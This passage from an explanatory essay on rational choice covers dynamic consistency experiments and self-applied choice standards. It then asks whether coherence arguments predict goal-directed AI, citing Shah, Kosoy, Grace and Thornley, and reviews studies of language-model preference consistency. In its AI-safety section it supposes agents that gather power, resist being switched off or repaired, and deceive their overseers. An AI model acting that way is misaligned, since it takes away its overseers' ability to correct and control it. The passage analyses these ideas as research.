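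A second bag held 200 numbered cards, with the same mix of colours among the odd cards as among the even ones. Participants chose one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even. Someone who chose blue for odd and yellow for even had exactly 67 winning cards, whatever the split between blue and yellow, while someone who chose red for both had 66. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even and let participants choose again. After the announcement, only red had a known chance of winning.

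To satisfy dynamic consistency, a participant had to keep the colour she had chosen for that kind of card. To satisfy subtree separability, she had to choose as she had from the first bag, though the researchers let people switch between blue and yellow.

| Participants | Number | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated subtree separability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averse to ambiguity | 51 | 47% | 26% |
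| Neutral | 66 | 21% | 21% |
| Everyone, including 40 others | 157 | 34% | 27% |

The pattern is clearest among the ambiguity-averse participants who had combined blue and yellow. After the announcement, 17 of these 22 switched to red and four kept their choice. Another 43 participants had chosen red for both kinds of card, although this gave them one fewer winning card. If these participants don't count as dynamically consistent, the share who satisfied the condition falls from 66 to 39 percent. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that many of them took a shortcut, since the combination was harder to understand and choosing red cost only about five cents on average.

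A redescriber could reply that €10 won at known odds is a different outcome from €10 won at unknown odds. On this description, the 17 who switched wanted, both times, a bet whose odds they knew when they placed it. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that someone with this taste won't switch from red to blue after the announcement. The redescriber could also say that the four who kept their choice valued having known the odds at the start. But if he chooses between these explanations only after seeing what each person did, the experiment can't count against him.

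Hill could also point out that the participants didn't know they would hear about the card and choose again, so their first choice may not have been a plan for that situation. For the same reason, the experiment can't distinguish between naive, sophisticated and resolute planners. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest telling participants about the second choice in advance, which would also make the experiment a better test of Hill's account.

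### Ending up with something you would have chosen

*Rational choice*, an essay on PhilArchive, proposes a standard that an agent can apply to herself. She lists the outcomes she could reach in a tree and asks which of them she would accept in a straight choice from the whole list. Her choices are rational if, in every tree, they can lead only to outcomes she would have accepted. In symbols, C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*), where T\* is the set of outcomes available in tree T, C(T\*) contains those she would accept from that set, and C\*(T) contains those her choices might produce.

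For example, someone prefers more wine to less whenever she chooses between two amounts, but if she could choose any amount she would have exactly one glass. At a party, the host offers her a first glass and, if she accepts it, a second. She ends up with either none or two. If she foresees this, she will want the host to limit her to one glass. The essay argues that anyone who fails the test can see what is wrong by her own standards, while nobody can talk a person who passes it out of her choices by appealing to her own standards.

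The standard allows some circular preferences. Suppose Maurice would accept either home or Rome in a single choice from all three holidays. If he can go to Rome now or choose between home and the mountains later, he should go to Rome, because later he would choose the mountains. He meets the standard if he makes suitable choices like this in every decision tree. If he would accept only home from the three, he fails to meet it, because in this tree he can end up only in Rome or in the mountains.

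The standard also forbids someone who chooses apples over bananas and apples over cherries from rejecting apples when all three are available. It doesn't require the contraction property.

This requires only that every outcome the agent's choices permit is one she would accept. Hammond's form of reduction is stronger, because it also requires her choices to permit every outcome she would accept. The essay's example is a hiring committee that would be happy with any of three candidates. If it has to eliminate them in stages, it always begins with the alphabetically last. That candidate then has no chance, though the committee might have picked them in a single choice among all three. This violates Hammond's condition, but the committee always appoints someone it finds acceptable.

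The polite guest raises a problem for the standard. With coarse outcomes, she takes the small slice when the only alternative is the medium or the large one, but she takes the medium one when all three are available. Suppose she must first choose between a plate with the small and medium slices and a plate with the small and large ones. If she then applies her rule, she gets the small slice from either plate, although she would have taken the medium one from the full set, so she fails the test. Her natural defence is that a medium slice with a larger one beside it is a different outcome from a medium slice without one, but the standard doesn't settle whether she may distinguish them. If outcomes include the whole tree, she can't face a single direct choice among the same outcomes, and the test no longer applies.

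The standard also assumes subtree separability, because it makes an agent's choice depend only on the tree ahead. An appendix extends the standard to uncertain outcomes and derives something close to the sure-thing principle. The derivation assumes that an agent chooses the same way at a later choice point shared by two trees, an assumption Machina's agent would reject.

### Why one tree isn't enough

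Even a model with a fixed form may rule out no behaviour in a small enough tree. If Ana's tree contained only Monday and Tuesday, a one-day memory would cover everything she had done, and any plan for the two evenings would be best under some table of values. The model becomes testable when different histories lead to the same remaining choice. Similarly, testing a norm requires several menus, and testing φ requires several lotteries at each date.

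The theorist has to fix the length of the memory, the norm or the shape of φ before seeing the choices, as with the motivating properties in Dietrich and List's framework. Loomes and Sugden's regret theory needs a fixed function R for the same reason, and a limit on the complexity of an artificial agent's utility function would also have to be specified precisely in advance.

Refuting such a model doesn't show that the agent is irrational. If Ana's choices are incompatible with a one-day memory, Monday's party may still matter to her on Wednesday. To call her irrational, a critic needs a reason why her preferences should have the form he proposed. Gul and Lantto's reason is that an agent who has lost nothing and gained no new options seems to have no grounds for changing her mind. The essay on rational choice offers another with its example of a drinker who can't get the one glass she wants.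 Both reasons depend on treating a prize or a glass of wine as the same outcome wherever it appears in the tree.

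## Whether coherence requirements constrain artificial agents

Critics of a person's choices can ask her what she cares about, but an AI system's answers to such questions may not be reliable. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, mainly want to predict what these systems will do. Some of them have used the arguments for expected utility to predict that capable agents will come to act as expected utility maximisers, or become "coherent". They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. A capable agent would notice this waste and stop, or its developers would correct it.

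Many people then assume that a utility maximiser pursues goals, and point out that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. On this argument, the axioms of rational choice would be a reason to expect dangerous machines. Whether the axioms support that conclusion depends on what the utility function is about.

### Shah's twitching robot

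In 2018 Rohin Shah objected to the further step. Take any policy, which is the AI term for a full plan. Write h for the history so far and a for the next action, and set

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, so no other behaviour can do better. This is the general construction for whole plans, except that it rewards compliance instead of penalising each departure. The two versions differ if an agent can end its own history. A robot whose policy is to shut down at its second step scores only 2. If it departed once to stay on and then complied for another 98 steps, it would score 99. Shah avoids this by assuming that histories never end, an assumption the version with penalties doesn't need.

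One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. Another agent always takes the option labelled "A". Both maximise a utility function of this kind, and nobody can exploit them, but neither seems to be pursuing a goal. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might gather resources and resist repairs, but the randomly driven robot has no motive to do so. If it breaks down, the utility function it maximises is one that rewards breaking down at exactly that moment.

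Shah still thinks AI systems could be dangerous, because people want them to get things done and may well build them to pursue goals. He attributes the danger to this fact about people rather than to the axioms. Richard Ngo examined the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and found Shah broadly correct, though he thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had suggested.

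### What counterfactual behaviour adds

Shah later conceded that saying a system maximises expected utility is not vacuous if we know what it would do in situations it never faces. He didn't think this saved the argument he was attacking, since that argument assumes only that a system is intelligent and so includes no information about what it would do in such situations.

The concession seems to conflict with his own construction, because a policy already includes choices at points the agent never reaches. The two are compatible once we specify which choices and which outcomes each concerns:

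| Choices we know about | What counts as an outcome | Is some utility function certain to fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One observed sequence | the whole history | yes |
| A full policy for one environment | the whole history | yes |
| Policies for several environments | the whole history | no |
| Policies for several environments | the history and the environment | yes |
| A full policy for one environment | a coarse result, such as money held | no |

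(A utility function that ranks everything equally fits any behaviour, so the table ignores it.)

Shah's construction belongs in the second row. His concession is correct for the last row and for the third, where the same history can occur in two environments, as it did in Herb's choices between shares. But if the counterfactual choices are only the unreached parts of one policy over whole histories, the construction still works, and Shah conceded more than he needed to.

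In the theorem that AI safety researchers cite most often, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, including independence, ranks lotteries by expected utility. But if a history includes the agent's own choices, two lotteries it can choose between never share an outcome, because each outcome includes the choice that led to it. The independence axiom therefore hardly constrains what such an agent does. Testing the axiom would require hypothetical preferences, such as which lottery over histories the agent would want someone else to run on its behalf. These are as hard to observe as the mother's ranking of impossible coin tosses.

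### Utility over states of the world

One reply to Shah is that people who predict that machines will be coherent usually imagine a utility function over states of the world, not over whole histories. A state is how things are at a given time, regardless of the actions that led to it.

Requiring utility to depend only on the current state excludes some behaviour. In a discussion of *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an essay on when it helps to describe an agent by its purposes, a reader proposes an agent that always moves from state A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If each move shows that the agent prefers the new state, no utility function over the three states can fit the behaviour. The essay's author replies that a utility function over the agent's history fits it easily.

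The reader's conclusion also does not follow, because an agent that valued all three states equally could cycle through them forever. The example needs a charge for each move, as in the dean's money pump. An agent maximizing a utility function that depends only on the final state and rises with money would never pay to return to a state where it could have stayed for free.

A state can still contain a lot of history. If it includes the agent's memory or bank statements, "state A after a full circle" differs from "state A at the start". Shah therefore doubts that the restriction helps unless states are very coarse and include only features that people care about. The restriction is then a rule of individuation, and it needs a defence just as the rules that philosophers proposed for Maurice do.

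The way developers train AI systems may provide that defence. If they grade a system only on whether its program runs or its proof is correct, training will tend to remove wasteful detours, and complex preferences over particular histories will have little chance to develop. This is a good reason to expect some systems to have preferences mostly about results. The reason is based on training, as Shah wanted, but it leaves open how closely a system's preferences will match what its developers graded.

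The choice of outcomes affects even predictions about what an agent is likely to do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a randomly generated utility function, where swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function. Suppose a robot can enter a workshop, where three buttons make three different products, or an empty room, where the same buttons do nothing. If outcomes include only results, there are four, and the best one is in the workshop with probability 3/4. If they also include button presses, there are six, three in each room, and the probability falls to 1/2. In this example, the robot tends to go where it has more power over results if its random goals concern only results, but not if they concern histories that include button presses.

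### Goals that are simpler than the behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI, accepts that Shah's construction makes expected utility maximisation empty. She proposes limiting how complicated the utility function may be, rather than what it can depend on. Shah's function contains the entire policy, so it is no simpler than the behaviour it explains, whereas a chess player's goal is much simpler than the moves that achieve it.

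Her definition compares costs of description. Let C(U) be the complexity of a utility function, D the complexity of the agent's beliefs, and C(π′) the complexity of a policy π′. An agent has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some utility function and some beliefs, every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D + C(U) + g.

Suppose it takes 200 units to describe the beliefs, 100 to describe the goal, and 1,000 to describe the simplest policy that does as well. Then g is 1,000 − 300 = 700. If a theorist writes the policy into the utility function, that function alone takes about 1,000 units to describe, which leaves nothing for g. The agent that always picks "A" also scores close to zero, because its policy is simple.

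Program length alone would be a poor measure of complexity here. "Do whatever is best, given this goal and these beliefs" is a short program, so even brilliant behaviour would count as simple. Kosoy therefore also counts computing time and memory, which exhaustive search uses heavily even though its program is short. She later gave a version that omits time and memory and relies on beliefs that no program can calculate exactly.

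*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure. An agent's "telos" is roughly the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function for which that behaviour is optimal. A machine that makes paperclips scores high and a pocket calculator scores low. But a real paperclip machine will sometimes make mistakes, and the simplest utility function for which its behaviour is exactly optimal has to account for every one, so the machine could score little better than the calculator. Kosoy avoids this problem by comparing an agent with policies that do at least as well, so the agent doesn't have to be perfect.

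Kosoy's requirement seems to answer the charge of emptiness, since it excludes contrived utility functions without relying on anyone's judgement about what is worth wanting. But although it ranks agents by how goal-directed they are, it doesn't show that capable agents will rank near the top. She conjectured that high scores are unlikely to arise by chance and that agents with high scores have well-defined goals. She now thinks her formal statement of the second conjecture is false, though another version may work.

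### Goals as a way of predicting

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez looks for a link between coherence and goals in how we predict behaviour. He agrees that Shah's argument is sound, but argues that although we can describe the twitching robot as a maximiser, doing so doesn't help us predict it. A program that predicts the robot by printing "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and then works out which twitch is best. With a chess program, however, the easiest way to predict the next move is to ask what would help it win.

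On this view, a system seems goal-directed to you if modelling it as an expected utility maximiser is your best way to predict it. It is goal-directed in a more objective sense if the shortest program that predicts it works that way. Shah objected that many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, predict their laptops best by treating them as having goals, yet they needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. This objection applies to the first sense but not the second, since an engineer could write a shorter predictor that mentions no goals. Another commenter pointed out a practical weakness in both. To check whether a new AI design fits the definition, we would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then we could probably see directly whether it would deceive us.

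MacDermott and colleagues have since made the idea more precise in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) by asking how well the hypothesis that a system is optimising a given utility function, or one from a given class, predicts its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that unqualified behavioural definitions are too permissive. If nothing a stone does can affect whether it gets cheese, whatever it does is optimal for getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is 0 for any goal the system can't affect, such as getting cheese for a mouse in a grid with no cheese. The critics reply that this may depend on exactly what "affecting" a goal means, and that similar examples could be harder to exclude.

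A simpler method is to give the system its goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) sets language models tasks in Blocksworld, a simulated world of blocks, and measures

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

If a model would score 20 by acting randomly and 80 by using its abilities fully, but actually scores 50, its GD is 0.5. Because the researchers choose the scoring rule in advance, a model can't count as successful for pursuing a different goal. GD is a useful measure of how much of its ability a model uses on an assigned task, but it doesn't measure whether the model has goals of its own.

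### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace focuses on what happens inside an incoherent agent, whereas the replies discussed above concern which utility functions should count. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that Shah's construction shows only that any behaviour is possible for a coherent agent, and that coherence could still make some behaviour much more likely.

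Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening-only access. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it upgraded for. If the program was weighing a preference for better memberships against a preference for more money, and weighed them differently each time, then it has a reason to change, even though an observer can describe it as wanting exactly this sequence. Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on where to go. The cars look the same now, but we should expect the second to drive off eventually.

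Grace expects pressure towards coherence to be, on the whole, pressure towards pursuing goals. An agent that trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. Settling on a rate makes it less wasteful, which gives it more effect on the world.

Dreier gave the same reply about people. It is the most convincing answer to the twitching robot, if the robot has something like preferences that its twitching frustrates. Grace accepts that the arguments may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, adds that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make reform worthwhile, treats the loss as a reason to change,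 and can alter its own preferences. An agent could fail the third condition by concluding that losing money must be good because it approved of every trade.

Grace also admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had a long time to respond to it, and many still make Allais's choices.

Pressure towards coherence also doesn't determine which differences an agent cares about. In Grace's example, an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, so it faces no internal pressure to change. Machina's mother could likewise become perfectly coherent and still want to toss a coin. The pressure acts on conflicts between the concerns an agent already has. To predict that this pressure will produce a dangerous system, we need to know that those concerns are about results in the world. Grace thinks they probably will be, since AI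 systems are likely to start out caring about ordinary things like money, points and clicks.

### No theorem about dominated strategies

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step in the argument for the prediction. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" to show that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none establishes this.

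The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes its axioms and doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show how inconsistent degrees of belief can lead someone to accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

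Thornley doubts completeness, the assumption that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of a lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. She has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, like Abraham's.

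Thornley points out that an agent with gaps in her preferences can avoid exploitation by following the rule "if I previously turned down some option, I won't choose anything I like less than it". Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. Without the rule, she may swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves her a dollar worse off. With it, she won't take A− after turning down A. She keeps the album and hasn't acted against any preference, since she doesn't prefer A− to B.

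Gustafsson replied that this rule gives up subtree separability, and that an agent choosing between B and A− has no reason to refuse A− just because she could once have had A. Thornley answered that he is predicting what advanced systems will do, not discussing what agents ought to do, and that a system with a good memory could easily follow such a rule. Thornley seems right on the question of prediction, because an argument that the rule is irrational doesn't show that no machine will follow it, especially when the machine loses nothing by doing so.

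The rule depends on the agent knowing in advance which trades it will face, which Thornley assumes. If the agent turns down A in favor of B and B then unexpectedly disappears, it may have to choose between A− and something even worse, both of which the rule forbids. Past refusals also restrict later choices, so an agent that has turned down enough options may act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts this but thinks it might take a very long time or never happen.

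Shah considers the gap in the theorems familiar. He thinks Thornley's point about completeness is the same as his own earlier point that no theorem shows an agent must have preferences at all. He and Thornley seem to disagree mainly about how serious it is to leave an assumption out of an informal summary.

Their objections are compatible, although they rely on opposite descriptions of outcomes. If outcomes are whole histories, Thornley's agent maximises some utility function, as every agent does, and Thornley grants this. If outcomes are the egg, the album and the dollar, no utility function represents the agent's preferences, but the agent still avoids dominated strategies. Its rule requires coarse outcomes, because the agent has to recognise A− as a worse version of something it turned down earlier.

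### How consistent language models are

Whether AI systems have coherent preferences is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from language models, which now run many AI agents. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, makes the largest claim. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results.

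They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have averages μₓ and μᵧ and standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, the chance of choosing x is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal curve. The fit improved as models grew. Among three outcomes, choices by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but for the largest models the rate was below 1 percent. Larger models also valued lotteries more nearly at the average utility of their prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

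These results are not trivial, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes in advance. A pet parrot counts as the same outcome whatever the alternative is and whichever letter labels it. If a model always picked "A", like Shah's agent, averaging its answers over the two orders of the options would make it look indifferent between all outcomes, even though its preference for "A" is perfectly coherent. This seems a sensible way to look for preferences about the world, but averaging can also hide inconsistency.

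Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' moral choices follow a consistent ranking. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, to choose the morally worse of two acts, each of which violated a different principle, such as loyalty or fairness. An outcome was the violation of a principle at a given severity. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, making 60 sets in all. A set passed the weakest test if the model followed a single ranking at least half the time on every pair. Only 36 sets passed, and 8 passed when the threshold was nine times in ten. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way it failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

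When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed the weakest test, with rankings that matched none of the individual sets. Simple numbers show how this can happen:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each set contains a cycle, but the average ranks A above B and B above C. One could restore consistency by treating "disloyalty, mentioned first" and "disloyalty, mentioned second" as different outcomes. Under Broome's rule this would surely fail, since the order of two sentences doesn't affect how wrong an act is. The study used the probabilities of each model's first word, before any reasoning, and models that reason first may answer differently.

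In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question the assumption that inconsistency is just noise around one ranking. They gave seven models pairs from four lists of 50 items: jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, cities to compare by population and isotopes to compare by half-life. Each item counted as the same outcome in every pair. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but showed a strong preference for sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Every model was still inconsistent on every list when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

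Their statistical test can reject preferences that come from a single ranking. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. That follows if the noise is the same for every outcome, but Mazeika and colleagues allow it to differ. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The second beats the third almost always, but the first beats the third only about 75 percent of the time, so these preferences fail the test. The cycle involving the athlete is stronger evidence, because no single ranking with independent noise of this kind can produce it.

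Chawla and colleagues think a model may contain several consistent rankings and draw on one at a time. Assuming several rankings often predicted new answers better than assuming a single one. On the runaway car, the effective number of rankings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 3.86 for GPT-OSS 20B, but Gemma's number was 3.12 on jokes. Some models also had several rankings for the populations of cities, where there is a right answer. So several rankings in the data don't necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values, and some of them may reflect gaps in its knowledge.

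Models can also be inconsistent when they answer on someone else's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied six models' numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay for one. The answers departed widely and persistently from the best-fitting single utility function. This matters for software that chooses for a user, but it is weaker evidence about the models' own preferences.

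None of these results settles Thornley's question. Mazeika and colleagues take decisiveness across many comparisons as a sign of completeness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness by the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) applies the standard definition to lotteries. Testing for gaps would require finding two options that a model chooses about equally often, improving one slightly, and checking whether the model's choices change. Even then, very noisy choices could look like a gap.

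Most of the models in these studies are small or outdated. If consistency rises with capability, as Mazeika and colleagues found, stronger systems may do better on all these tests.

### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a consistent ranking may have little to do with goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven models. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved among various religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices.

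They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. Each prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. For each model, the researchers compared work done for an outcome it had ranked high with work done for one it had ranked low. They also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges, who were other language models, would notice:

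| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against not urging it | 76.8% |
| Calling it "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models had stable rankings, could improve their work when told to, and did worse work for harmful causes, but they didn't try harder for outcomes they had ranked higher.

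A defender of coherent goals could say that the outcomes weren't the same in both parts. A model that prefers one life-saving programme to another may not believe that a fictional sponsor will pay for it, or that a better essay will make any difference. This objection is fair, and researchers could test it by making the consequences more believable. But the defender would also have to explain why the harmful causes made the work worse, since their sponsor was just as fictional. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the effect may come from that training and not from any ranking of outcomes.
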